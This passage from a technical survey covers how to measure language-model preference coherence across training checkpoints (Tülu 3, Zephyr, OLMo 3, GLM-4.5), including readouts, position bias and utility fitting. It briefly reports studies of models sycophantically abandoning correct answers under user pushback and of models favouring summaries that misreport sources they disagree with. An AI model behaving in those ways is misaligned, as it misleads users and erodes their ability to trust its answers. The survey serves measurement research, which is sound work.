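# How preference coherence changes across the training stages of language models

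## Training stages and the meaning of coherent preferences

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of ordinary text, which produces a model that can continue a document. Later stages use example answers, comparisons between answers and automatic checks to produce an assistant that follows instructions and, when asked, picks which of two things it would prefer. Preference coherence is how consistent these choices are with those of a single agent with stable preferences. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at particular points in training. Outsiders can use them to give a model the same choices before and after a stage and see whether its answers have become more coherent.

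Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that larger language models make more coherent choices than smaller ones. This result concerns the size of a model and its pretraining, and does not show what each training stage contributes at a fixed size.

### The stages and what each loss rewards

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens to pretrain OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it rewards accurate prediction of text.

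Mid-training keeps that loss and changes the data. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on the model of that name, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University use the term for training on medium-sized, domain-specific datasets that include instruction data. Ai2 also included instructions and written-out reasoning in OLMo 3's mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens, to prepare the model for later training. A base model is a model that has finished pretraining and any mid-training but has not yet been trained to answer as an assistant. It may still have seen questions followed by answers.

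Post-training is all training after the base model, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects instructions x with example answers y and maximises log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. This trains the model to imitate the example answers, and the loss includes no comparison between answers.

Comparisons enter with preference data, in which a judge has marked one answer to a prompt as chosen (y_c) and another as rejected (y_r). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them in two steps. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, set out the standard version. A reward model r learns to score answers by maximising

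log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The language model then learns to write answers with a high score, minus a penalty of β times its divergence from the model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same goal without a separate reward model. Write d(y) for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer y above its starting value. DPO maximises

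log σ( β · ( d(y_c) − d(y_r) ) ).

This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can decrease even when both become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls further.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model in RLHF with a program that checks answers. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns a fixed reward, and a wrong one earns zero. Lambert and colleagues set the reward at 10 and, for their 8-billion-parameter model, β at 0.05. The ideal solution to an objective of this form multiplies the starting odds of a right answer against a wrong one by e^(10/0.05), or e^200, which makes a right answer practically certain. Real runs stop long before that point, but they still push the model towards right answers.

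None of these losses involves preferences between states of the world. RLHF and DPO use pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the preferences between them belong to the judge, which for Tülu 3's DPO data was OpenAI's GPT-4o. A reward model assigns one number to each option, as a utility function does, but the numbers reflect the judge's preferences among answers. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values. If a stage changes how a model chooses between, say, a clinic and a park, the change is a side effect of training on something else, unless the stage's data happened to cover that kind of choice.

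### Completeness, transitivity and invariance

A forced-choice test shows a model two outcomes and asks which it would prefer, "A" or "B". If a village can afford only one new building, and the options are a clinic, a park or a library, the test might ask the model to choose between the clinic and the park. Mazeika and colleagues used a test of this kind on 500 outcomes. They ask about each pair several times in both orders and pool the answers into a probability, for instance 90 per cent for the clinic over the park.

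Completeness requires that for any two outcomes, the model prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. It rules out gaps, where the model has no ranking of the two. Forced choice is bad at finding gaps because the model must pick an option even when it has no ranking. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from a gap. If the model is indifferent between the clinic and the park, adding a bench to the park should tip the choice towards the park, but it may not if the model has no ranking. Mazeika and colleagues use a rougher proxy, the average confidence with which a model chooses an option. But indifference satisfies completeness, so an even split isn't necessarily a defect, and the proxy rises whenever choices get firmer for any reason. They acknowledge that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or random.

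Transitivity requires that a model which prefers the clinic to the park, and the park to the library, also prefers the clinic to the library. If it instead prefers the library to the clinic, its preferences form a cycle. With three outcomes and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of choice, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, so a model that chooses at random still avoids a cycle three times in four. Transitivity also applies to ties. If the clinic ties with the park and the park ties with the library, but the model prefers the clinic to the library, its preferences violate transitivity even though they contain no cycle.

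A utility function represents a model's choices if it gives each outcome x a number U(x), with U(x) greater than U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y. For a model that ranks clinic, park, library in that order, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work, and so do 100, 5 and 0, since only the order matters. No numbers work in the case with ties, because the clinic would need the same number as the park, the park the same number as the library, and the clinic a higher number than the library. For any finite list of outcomes, such numbers exist if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive, where transitivity also applies to ties.

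Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, makes much of the "if and only if" in results of this kind. A model that passes the full set of checks has choices that some well-defined objective explains, and no further test of the same data can reject it on grounds of rationality. The objective itself could still be terrible. Real choices come as probabilities and contain some noise, so researchers usually ask a softer question, how well one number per outcome predicts the choices. That is the utility fit. (Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility is a bell curve instead of a point.)

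Invariance to description requires that a choice stay the same when only the wording changes. The utility function above implicitly assumes this, because it assigns numbers to outcomes rather than to descriptions of them. A model might rank clinic, park, library when the question is worded in terms of what the village will gain, and the reverse when it is worded in terms of what the village will go without, though the buildings on offer are identical. Its choices are complete and transitive within each wording but contradict each other across the two. Andrews recommends specifying the formal problem first, then writing several descriptions of it and counting any differences in choice between them as violations.

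### Preference, firmness, fit and calibration

Claims that training makes a model "more coherent" often treat several properties as one, even though they can change independently. The examples below give how often each invented checkpoint would choose the outcome named first.

| Invented checkpoint | Clinic over park | Park over library | Clinic over library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 60% | 60% | 69% |
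| Firm | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Reversed | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Circular | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Firm and Reversed are equally firm and coherent but disagree about which outcome is best. Firm and Circular are about equally firm, but no set of three numbers can reproduce Circular's choices. Faint and Firm rank the outcomes the same way, and a utility function with evenly spaced values fits both to the nearest percentage point.

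The step from Faint to Firm is sharpening, in which probabilities move towards 0 or 1 while the preferred option stays the same. Sharpening raises μ-decisiveness, the average strength of preference implied by a fitted utility model. It can also look like a gain in coherence. If a researcher draws one answer per pair and looks for cycles, Faint will produce one about 22 per cent of the time and Firm about 2 per cent, although the underlying utilities fit both equally well. So if the cycle rate falls after a training stage, researchers need to check how much firmness changed before concluding that the stage made preferences more consistent.

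A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Calibration concerns beliefs, and measuring it requires an answer key, which measuring coherence does not. Andrews points out that a model can be well calibrated on many events but incoherent, or coherent but badly calibrated. For example, a forecaster who says "90 per cent rain, 10 per cent dry" every day in a town where it rains on half the days is coherent but badly calibrated.

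A comparison of training stages should include the model's beliefs, because choices under uncertainty depend on both beliefs and preferences. Expected utility theory values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model assigns a utility of 1 to the clinic, 0.6 to the park and 0 to the library. It can choose either the park for certain or a gamble that yields the clinic if some event occurs and the library if it doesn't. The gamble is better when the event is more than 60 per cent likely. If a training stage raises the model's estimate of that probability from 50 to 80 per cent, the model will switch from the park to the gamble, and a researcher who looks only at choices will wrongly report a change in preference.

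Researchers can measure both a model's preferences between outcomes and its answers to factual questions by the probability it assigns to an answer letter. A training stage that pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 in general should therefore affect both, but only for the factual questions can researchers also check whether the added confidence is justified. It may not be, because a right-or-wrong reward can favour more certainty than the evidence supports. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, answer X is right with probability 0.7 and answer Y with probability 0.3. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model assigns exactly those probabilities. Under a right-or-wrong reward, however, the model is rewarded 70 per cent of the time if it always answers X, and only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if it answers in proportion to the probabilities.

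### Which checkpoints isolate which stage

Comparing stages requires a lineage, a series of checkpoints in which each was trained from the one before. Tülu 3, also from Ai2, provides the clearest example. Lambert and colleagues start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and release a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Neighbouring checkpoints differ by a single stage, but the stages are far from equal in size. RLVR uses about 30,000 prompts, on mathematics and on instructions with checkable constraints, and raises the 8B model's average benchmark score only from 64.7 to 65.1, whereas DPO raised it from 60.6 to 64.7. Finding no change in coherence after this RLVR step would therefore be weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

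The Zephyr lineage is shorter and has no reinforcement learning stage. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on the base model Mistral 7B, using about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then ran DPO on answers rated by GPT-4. When they applied DPO directly to the base model, it failed to learn from the feedback at all. Comparing the SFT and DPO models therefore shows what DPO does to a model that can already answer questions.

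OLMo 3 has a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct branch, which answers directly. Each goes through its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think SFT starts from the base model, but Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct SFT from the Think SFT model because doing so raised the average score of an intermediate 7B checkpoint from 44.5 to 47.8. They found no remnants of thinking traces in the resulting model's answers, so its output doesn't reveal that it was trained from a Think model. The stage table in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think* doesn't show this either. It lists the same 7B base model for both branches, which wrongly suggests that Instruct SFT follows directly on the base.

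Two other features of OLMo 3 matter for attributing changes to a training stage. Its final stage combines verifiable rewards with scores from a language model judge, so the name "RLVR" is only partly accurate. Ai2 also released RL-Zero models, which apply reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base and so let researchers study it without prior SFT or DPO.

| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | What lies between |
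|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | Tülu 3 SFT | SFT |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 DPO | DPO |
| Tülu 3 DPO | Tülu 3 final | RLVR |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr SFT | SFT |
| Zephyr SFT | Zephyr 7B | DPO |
| OLMo 3 7B base | Think SFT | SFT on long reasoning |
| Think SFT | Think DPO | DPO |
| Think DPO | Think final | RL with mixed rewards |
| Think SFT | Instruct SFT (7B) | A second SFT, on direct answers |
| OLMo 3 7B base | Instruct SFT (7B) | Two SFT runs |
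| Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | DPO |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct final | RL with mixed rewards |
| OLMo 3 7B base | RL-Zero | RL alone |
| GLM-4.5 base | GLM-4.5 | Many stages, none isolated |

Even a clean comparison of checkpoints before and after one training stage shows only the effect of that run, with its particular data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, where they measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. In the OLMo 3 7B Instruct lineage, the rate rose from 12 per cent after SFT to 32 per cent after DPO, then held steady through reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3 8B, however, it fell slightly at the DPO stage, so the rise is not a general effect of DPO. Much of OLMo 3's preference data pairs a chosen answer from a large Qwen3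 model with a rejected one from a small Qwen3 model, and the large model is far more prone to giving in to the user. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3's DPO stage on pairs built that way, the rate more than doubled from its SFT level. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the OLMo 3 pairs, it dropped to 0.6 per cent. A change in coherence measured in a single lineage could likewise depend on that run's data rather than on the stage in general.

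GLM-4.5 is at the other extreme, because every training stage after pretraining falls between its base and finished models. Zhipu AI's model card, *GLM 4.5 Base*, confirms that both were released at two sizes. The base model in *GLM-4.5* is the last pretraining checkpoint, without instruction data. After mid-training, the developers trained three specialist models, for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. They then used millions of the specialists' answers for SFT of a single general model, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The final model therefore learned some of the effects of the specialists' reinforcement learning through SFT, so even a full set of intermediate checkpoints would not cleanly separate the effects of the two methods. Comparing the base and finished models can show that later training changed preference coherence,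 but not which stage changed it.

The same caution applies to product names. A difference between a model labelled "instruct" and one labelled "thinking" may not come from reasoning training alone. In OLMo 3 7B, the two finished models branch from the Think SFT checkpoint. The Instruct model then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, while the Think model went through DPO and reinforcement learning with different preference data and different limits on answer length. The Think model also writes out its reasoning during the test, which could change its choices even if the weights were the same. The effect of written reasoning can be tested separately in GLM-4.5, because the same weights can answer with or without it.

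## Asking base and chat checkpoints the same questions

A chat model usually answers a forced-choice question with the letter of an option. A base model may instead add a third option or write another exam question, because it has mostly learned to continue documents. Researchers therefore tend to adapt the test to each checkpoint. These changes can affect the measured coherence even if training didn't change the model's preferences.

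### Wording the choice

The question needs two outcomes, two labels and a place for the answer, for example "A: the village gets a clinic. B: the village gets a park. Which do you prefer? Answer:". Tuned models can answer this prompt as written. For base models, researchers often put a few solved examples before the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes using three with the OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B base models, whose answers tend to be unstable when they are asked directly. The examples came in two versions with the same content, one with lists and bold type and one without, to isolate the effect of formatting.

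Examples can also change which position a model favours. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a multiple-choice knowledge test with every correct answer at (A), then with every correct answer at (B), and so on. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, varied by 15.3 points between the best and worst positions without examples, and by 56.9 points with five examples. For the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 the spread rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points, though for Qwen3-32B it fell from 7.8 to 3.4. If only the base model gets examples, some of its position bias may come from them. Giving every checkpoint the same examples, or none, is safer. Any examples should have A and B as the answer equally often and cover matters of fact, so that they don't suggest what to prefer.

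Some tests let a model answer without choosing either option. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, compares a binary choice with a version that adds "equal preference" and "depends" options. The added options can reveal indifference that a forced choice hides, but a model will also use them more after a training stage that teaches it to hedge. Questions with these options belong in a separate run, with the same options for every checkpoint.

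### Text completion or chat format

A chat template adds markers to the question that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Tuned models learned to answer in this format, while base models mostly did not. Giving every model the question as plain text keeps the input constant, but tuned models don't usually receive questions that way. Giving each model its own format is more realistic, but then both the format and the weights change between base and SFT.

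Prompting a chat model in plain text can distort its answers enough to reverse a result. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models to choose an action in a scenario and, in a separate call, to judge which action was right. In versions with no pressure to misbehave, OLMo 3 7B Instruct with its chat template put more probability on the rule-breaking option when acting than when judging. In plain text, it put more on that option when judging. Tülu 3 8B also showed a reversal, but Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not, although both come from the same base weights. Researchers therefore can't measure the distortion in one model and apply the same correction to others.

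Comparisons between two tuned checkpoints, such as SFT and DPO, avoid most of this problem because both can use the chat template. However, OLMo 3's template inserts a default system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) if the researcher doesn't supply one. Printing the exact text each checkpoint receives will reveal such differences.

### Token probabilities or sampled answers

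Anyone with the weights can read the probability of each label directly. If p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the next token is "A" or "B", the model's preference for A is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Counting the model's written answers instead mixes its preference with whether it answers at all.

Parikh (2026) shows in *The One-Word Census* that sampled answers and probabilities can give very different results. The census makes 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", and checks how often a model gives the answer most common among 105 other models. In sampled answers from Ai2's OLMo 3.1 32B, that share rose from 23 per cent for the base model to 54 per cent after SFT. Parikh then compared the probabilities the model gave to about six popular candidates in each category. The most common answer ranked first in 68 per cent of categories both before and after SFT, though its share of the candidates'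 total probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58. So SFT taught the model to answer and strengthened its preferences among the candidates, but on this measure its top choice matched the other models' no more often than before.

Token probabilities have their own weakness, mainly in tuned models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B puts 0.995 of its probability on a single opening token when it answers mathematics problems, while the base model spreads its probability more widely. If a model puts that much probability on a word other than a label, the formula above can use only the remaining half a per cent. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresent what tuned models go on to write, especially where they are likely to refuse, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers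 are more robust than first-token probabilities to changes in the prompt.

Starting the model's reply with text such as "Answer:" makes a label the natural next token. Setting a minimum for p(A) + p(B) identifies cases where the model still puts too much probability on other tokens. Reblitz-Richardson set this minimum at 0.5.

### Showing both orders

Suppose a base model picks X over Y with probability 0.80 when X comes first and 0.40 when X comes second. The average of the two is its preference for X, and half the difference is its position bias.

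| Checkpoint | X first | X second | Preference for X | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Tuned | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The true change in preference is 0.30. A researcher who always puts X first will see a rise from 0.80 to 0.95, half the true change. If X is always second, the rise is from 0.40 to 0.85. Training will then seem to have turned a preference for Y into a strong preference for X, although both checkpoints prefer X. Showing each pair once in a random order doesn't solve this either, because the bias cancels on average across many pairs but still adds noise to each one. This noise is larger in the base model, so its choices will look less consistent than they are.

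The fall in position bias from 0.20 to 0.05 overstates how much the pull towards the first option weakened, because probabilities near 1 have little room to move. On the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), half the difference between the two orders is 0.90 for the base model and 0.60 for the tuned one, a drop of only a third. If it had stayed at 0.90 while the preference became as firm as the tuned model's, position bias in the table would still have fallen to about 0.08, so firmer preferences account for most of the apparent improvement.

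Swapping the order of the outcomes also swaps their labels, so averaging over both orders removes any bias toward the letter A along with any bias toward the option listed first. The average doesn't show which of these biases the model had.

### Invalid answers, temperature and reasoning

The same parser should turn every checkpoint's sampled replies into choices. Reblitz-Richardson's parser tries a fixed series of rules, such as looking for an answer line or a lone letter, and leaves refusals and hedges unresolved instead of guessing. The treatment of unresolved replies can matter more than the parsing. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) leaves unparseable replies out of its accuracy figures, which is reasonable for a single model but risky when comparing training stages. If a tuned checkpoint refuses the 20 hardest of 100 pairs and the base model answers all 100, dropping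 the refusals gives the tuned checkpoint an easier test. The comparison should use only pairs that every checkpoint answered, and the report should state how many each one failed to answer.

Temperature controls the amount of randomness in sampling. At temperature 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. In the example above, temperature 0 turns the base model's 0.80 and 0.40 into 1 and 0, which gives a preference of 0.50 and a position bias of 0.50. The tuned model's figures become 1 and 1, which gives a preference of 1.00 and no position bias, so training would appear to have taken the model from complete indifference to complete certainty.

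Published tests use different sampling temperatures. Ajayi and colleagues ran ten trials in each order at temperature 0, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also describes eliciting utilities at 0. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes using temperature 1 and, for open-weight models, recording the scores of the label tokens before any sampling. Temperature 1 is better for comparing stages, because repeated trials at 0 mostly return the same answer and can't show how strong a preference is. With ten samples per order, the standard error is still about 0.10 for the base model's preference in the example and about 0.07 for the tuned model's, so sampling noise alone will make the base model look somewhat less consistent. Reading the label tokens' probabilities directly avoids this noise.

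Default settings can interfere even when the stated temperature is the same. Many samplers keep only the most likely tokens, up to some total probability. If that total is 0.9, a choice probability of 0.95 becomes 1.00 while 0.80 stays the same, so the setting sharpens only the checkpoint with the stronger preference. Reblitz-Richardson had to correct for a sampler that had applied each model's default cutoff. Settings are harder to control for models behind a commercial interface. When Parikh requested temperature 0 for the word census, only 58 of the 105 models as served applied it.

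The last setting to hold constant is whether the model reasons in writing. Ajayi and colleagues measured strict monotonicity, the share of tests in which improving an option never lowers the rate at which the model picks it. Turning reasoning on raised it from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent in the full GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent in GLM-4.5. Reasoning can therefore raise or lower measured coherence without any further training. Their figure for GLM-4.5 Base comes from log-probabilities, so it differs from the others in how preferences were measured as well as in training. Li and colleagues found that reasoning nearly removes position bias in some models.

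The main comparison should therefore run without reasoning, since every checkpoint can answer that way in some form. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how to switch off reasoning in OLMo 3's Think checkpoints by starting the reply with an empty thinking block, so that the model goes straight to its answer.

### When the readout decides which stage gets the credit

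In one study of training stages, the choice of readout changed the answer. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend some brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the brand named most often. For running shoes, models most often named Nike but picked Brooks. Parikh then looked for the stage at which this taste appears in OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B.

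Parikh gave the models at every stage the same list of three brands and the question "Which one would you pick?". The base models got it as text to complete, and the tuned checkpoints got it in their chat format without a system prompt. Parikh started each reply with "I'd pick" and added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each brand's name. Each list was given in both orders because the base models favoured whichever brand came first. The table shows the probability of the commonly picked brand against the commonly named one, averaged over the 26 categories.

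| Lineage | Base | SFT | Change from SFT to DPO | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points | +16 to +33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points | +6 to +16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points | +7 to +25 |

The DPO changes are the best-supported part of this result, since both checkpoints answered in chat format and all three intervals exclude zero. The small changes from base to SFT are harder to interpret because the format also switched from plain text to chat, so an effect of format could be hiding an effect of training, or the reverse. DPO is unlikely to have taught these picks by example. Parikh searched the 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo 3 for recommendation requests in the 26 categories and found only three in which the chosen answer named the commonly picked brand first. However, the study measures which brand a model picks, not whether its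 choices are coherent.

Two further checks give different timing from the table. In one, Parikh compared log-probabilities with sampled picks on the same lists, which the SFT checkpoints had written. In OLMo 3 7B, the log-probability share of the commonly picked brand rose from 37 to 51 per cent at DPO and then stayed level. The sampled share barely moved at DPO, from 34 to 36 per cent, and reached 42 per cent only after reinforcement learning. In the other two lineages, both measures rose at DPO.

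The second disagreement comes from how the question is asked. When Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B for a recommendation without giving it a list, its answers had already shifted strongly towards the commonly picked brand at SFT. When the model picked from a list, that shift did not appear until DPO. The stage at which a preference appears therefore depends partly on the test, so a claim about it should rest on more than one test.

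### Scoring one set of outputs under every checkpoint

Researchers can also compare checkpoints without asking them for answers, by collecting one set of outputs and calculating how likely each checkpoint is to produce them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study when models begin to favour summaries that misreport a source they disagree with.

They sampled 128 summaries per prompt from the final OLMo 3 7B Instruct checkpoint, labelled each as faithful or unfaithful, and kept the prompts that had at least one of each. Every summary y of a prompt x then received a score from the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints:

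s(x, y) = ( log P(y | x) − log P(y) ) / |y|,

where P is the checkpoint's probability and |y| is the length of the summary. Subtracting log P(y) removes the credit a summary would get for being likely text without the prompt, and dividing by length stops long summaries from scoring differently just because they are long. Two numbers summarise each checkpoint. One is how often a faithful summary outscores an unfaithful one for the same prompt, and the other is the average difference between their scores.

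All four checkpoints favoured faithful summaries overall. On safety-related sources this preference dropped sharply at DPO and only partly recovered afterwards, while on other sources DPO had little effect. In summaries the checkpoints wrote themselves, Zahraei and colleagues found that the gap in faithfulness between sources the model agreed with and sources it disagreed with grew from 5.0 points after SFT to 11.3 after DPO.

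For a study of preferences, the fixed outputs could be as short as "I choose the clinic" and "I choose the park". Parikh's brand scores already work in much this way. Scoring fixed outputs suits base models because they don't have to follow an instruction or produce a readable answer, and no checkpoint can refuse. It also helps distinguish sharpening from changes in ranking. If a stage doubled every difference in score, the average difference would double, but the share of pairs in which the faithful summary scores higher would stay the same. A change in that share means some rankings changed.

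Scoring existing summaries doesn't show what a checkpoint would write itself. A model may score one summary above another and in practice write neither. The source of the summaries can also bias the comparison. Zahraei and colleagues took all of theirs from the final checkpoint, in that checkpoint's style, and kept only prompts on which it didn't always make the same choice. This excluded prompts on which an earlier checkpoint's choices varied but the final one's didn't. Drawing equal numbers of outputs from every checkpoint would reduce this bias but require more labelling.

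### A minimum protocol

1. Fix the pairs, wording and labels in advance. Use no solved examples, or the same balanced set for every checkpoint.
2. Give every checkpoint, base or tuned, the same plain text, ending just before the label. Load all the weights at the same numerical precision.
3. Read the label probabilities at temperature 1, without reasoning and without discarding unlikely tokens. Do this in both orders, and report preference and position bias separately.
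4. Keep only the pairs for which every checkpoint puts at least half its probability on the labels in both orders. Report how many pairs each checkpoint fails.
5. Repeat a sample of the pairs in each model's native format: the chat template for tuned checkpoints and ordinary text completion for the base model. Let the models write their answers this time, with equal numbers in each order and one parser for all. If this check puts the change at a different stage from the main readout, report both results and don't credit either stage alone.

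## Fitting a utility function at each checkpoint

Once every checkpoint has answered the same questions, researchers can fit a utility function to each checkpoint's choices. They summarise the fit with two scores, held-out accuracy and μ-decisiveness. A training stage can change one score without changing the other.

### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". These form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about one by one, so they use the fitted utilities to choose which pairs to ask about. They first ask about a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit a utility model to the answers. They then ask about pairs whose outcomes have similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, refit the model, and repeat. In most experiments they ask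 each question ten times at temperature 1.

The Thurstonian model treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). At each choice, the language model behaves as if it drew a utility for both options and took the higher one. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

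P(x ≻ y) = Φ( ( μ(x) − μ(y) ) / √( σ²(x) + σ²(y) ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. If the clinic has a mean of 1, the park a mean of 0.5, and both a variance of 1, the clinic wins with probability Φ(0.5/√2), or about 64 per cent. Fitting the model means searching for the means and variances that make the observed choices most likely.

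The choices don't determine these numbers completely. The probabilities stay the same if every mean is shifted by the same amount, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same factor, so researchers need a convention to fix the scale. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), which implants beliefs in models and uses preference coherence to check for damage, sets every σ to 1. The firmness of a choice then depends only on the gap between the means. Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate σ for each outcome, so a firm choice can reflect either a large gap or small variances. Fitted probabilities can be compared between the two setups, but raw utilities can't.

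### Held-out accuracy

Fitting a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes takes a thousand parameters, enough to reproduce some of the noise in the data, so a fair test uses pairs kept out of the fit. For each of these pairs, Mazeika and colleagues check whether the language model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. Guessing would get 50 per cent right. They report that averaging answers over both orders of presenting the two outcomes before fitting gave much better held-out accuracy across a wide range of models.

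The paper's main finding is that held-out accuracy rises steadily with scale. However, the list of models for most experiments, which has 33 entries although the main text counts 23, includes only chat and instruct models. A base model of the same size might have scored just as well or far worse.

To compare checkpoints in a lineage, the method needs the same test set for every checkpoint, preferably a random sample of pairs drawn in advance and kept out of every fit. Adaptive questioning favours pairs whose options have similar utilities, and these pairs differ between checkpoints. Test pairs taken from each checkpoint's own questions would therefore differ in content and difficulty.

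Sharpening alone can also raise held-out accuracy when accuracy is measured against sampled answers. Suppose a checkpoint chooses the clinic over the park with probability 0.6, and a researcher draws 20 answers. The park will win a majority in about 13 per cent of such samples and tie in another 12 per cent. If half the ties count as correct, perfectly correct utilities would match the observed winner only about 81 per cent of the time. If the next training stage raises the probability to 0.9, accuracy on such pairs would rise to nearly 100 per cent with no change in the ranking. Reading the label probabilities directly avoids the problem, because a probability of 0.6 shows that the clinic is preferred without any sampling error.

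### μ-decisiveness

The second score, μ-decisiveness, measures how strongly the model prefers one outcome in a pair over the other, regardless of which it prefers. It is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, usually multiplied by 100, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one outcome over the other. For each pair, |2P − 1| is 0 for an even split and 1 for a certain choice.

With every variance set to 1, the score for a pair depends only on the gap between the two utilities. A gap of 0.5 gives P = Φ(0.354) = 0.638 and a score of 0.28, while a gap of 2 gives P = Φ(1.414) = 0.921 and a score of 0.84. Multiplying all utilities by four therefore triples the first pair's score without changing the ranking of outcomes. The predicted winner of each pair also stays the same, because every fitted probability remains on the same side of one half.

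Three of the invented checkpoints from the village example show how the score works on a short but complete list. Firmness here is 100 times the average of |2p − 1| over the checkpoint's actual choice probabilities p.

| Invented checkpoint | Clinic over park | Park over library | Clinic over library | Firmness of choices | μ-decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 60% | 60% | 69% | 26 | 26 |
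| Firm | 90% | 90% | 99% | 86 | 86 |
| Circular | 90% | 90% | 10% | 80 | 0 |

Faint and Firm have the same ranking and equally good fits, but their scores are 60 points apart. Circular scores zero even though its preferences are nearly as strong as Firm's. Each outcome beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so the best-fitting utilities are all equal. Nutter and colleagues describe μ-decisiveness as a measure of how consistently a model prefers one item to another. That description fits Circular's case, but the gap between Faint and Firm comes from the strength of their preferences. A low score can come from weak or contradictory preferences, and the score alone doesn't show which.

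The score also relies on extrapolation. Nutter and colleagues collect 12,500 comparisons per model and then average over all 124,750 pairs, so the model was never given at least about 90% of the pairs. If a single number per outcome describes the model's preferences badly, most of the score depends on predicted choices that the model might not make. Accuracy on held-out comparisons tests for this problem.

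The size of a change is hard to read too. Suppose that the fitted utilities of the 500 outcomes themselves follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. For two random outcomes, the gap divided by √2 is then a normal draw with standard deviation s, which can be written as s·z, with z standard normal. The pair's score |2Φ(s·z) − 1| equals the probability that a second standard normal draw is smaller in size than s·z. The average score is thus the probability that the ratio of two standard normal draws is smaller in size than s. That ratio follows a well-known distribution, the Cauchy, which gives

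μ-decisiveness = (2/π) · arctan(s).

Under this assumption, doubling every utility raises a score of 33 to about 54, but a score of 85 only to about 92. A training stage that adds 21 points to a weak model and 7 to a strong one may therefore have doubled the utilities in both.

Any comparison of stages should therefore report held-out accuracy and μ-decisiveness together. If μ-decisiveness rises while accuracy on label probabilities stays level, sharpening is the likely explanation. If accuracy rises too, the choices have also become easier to rank.

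A more direct test for sharpening reuses the earlier checkpoint's utilities. The researcher keeps them fixed and fits just one new number, a multiplier c, to the later checkpoint's choices:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( c · ( μ(x) − μ(y) ) / √2 ).

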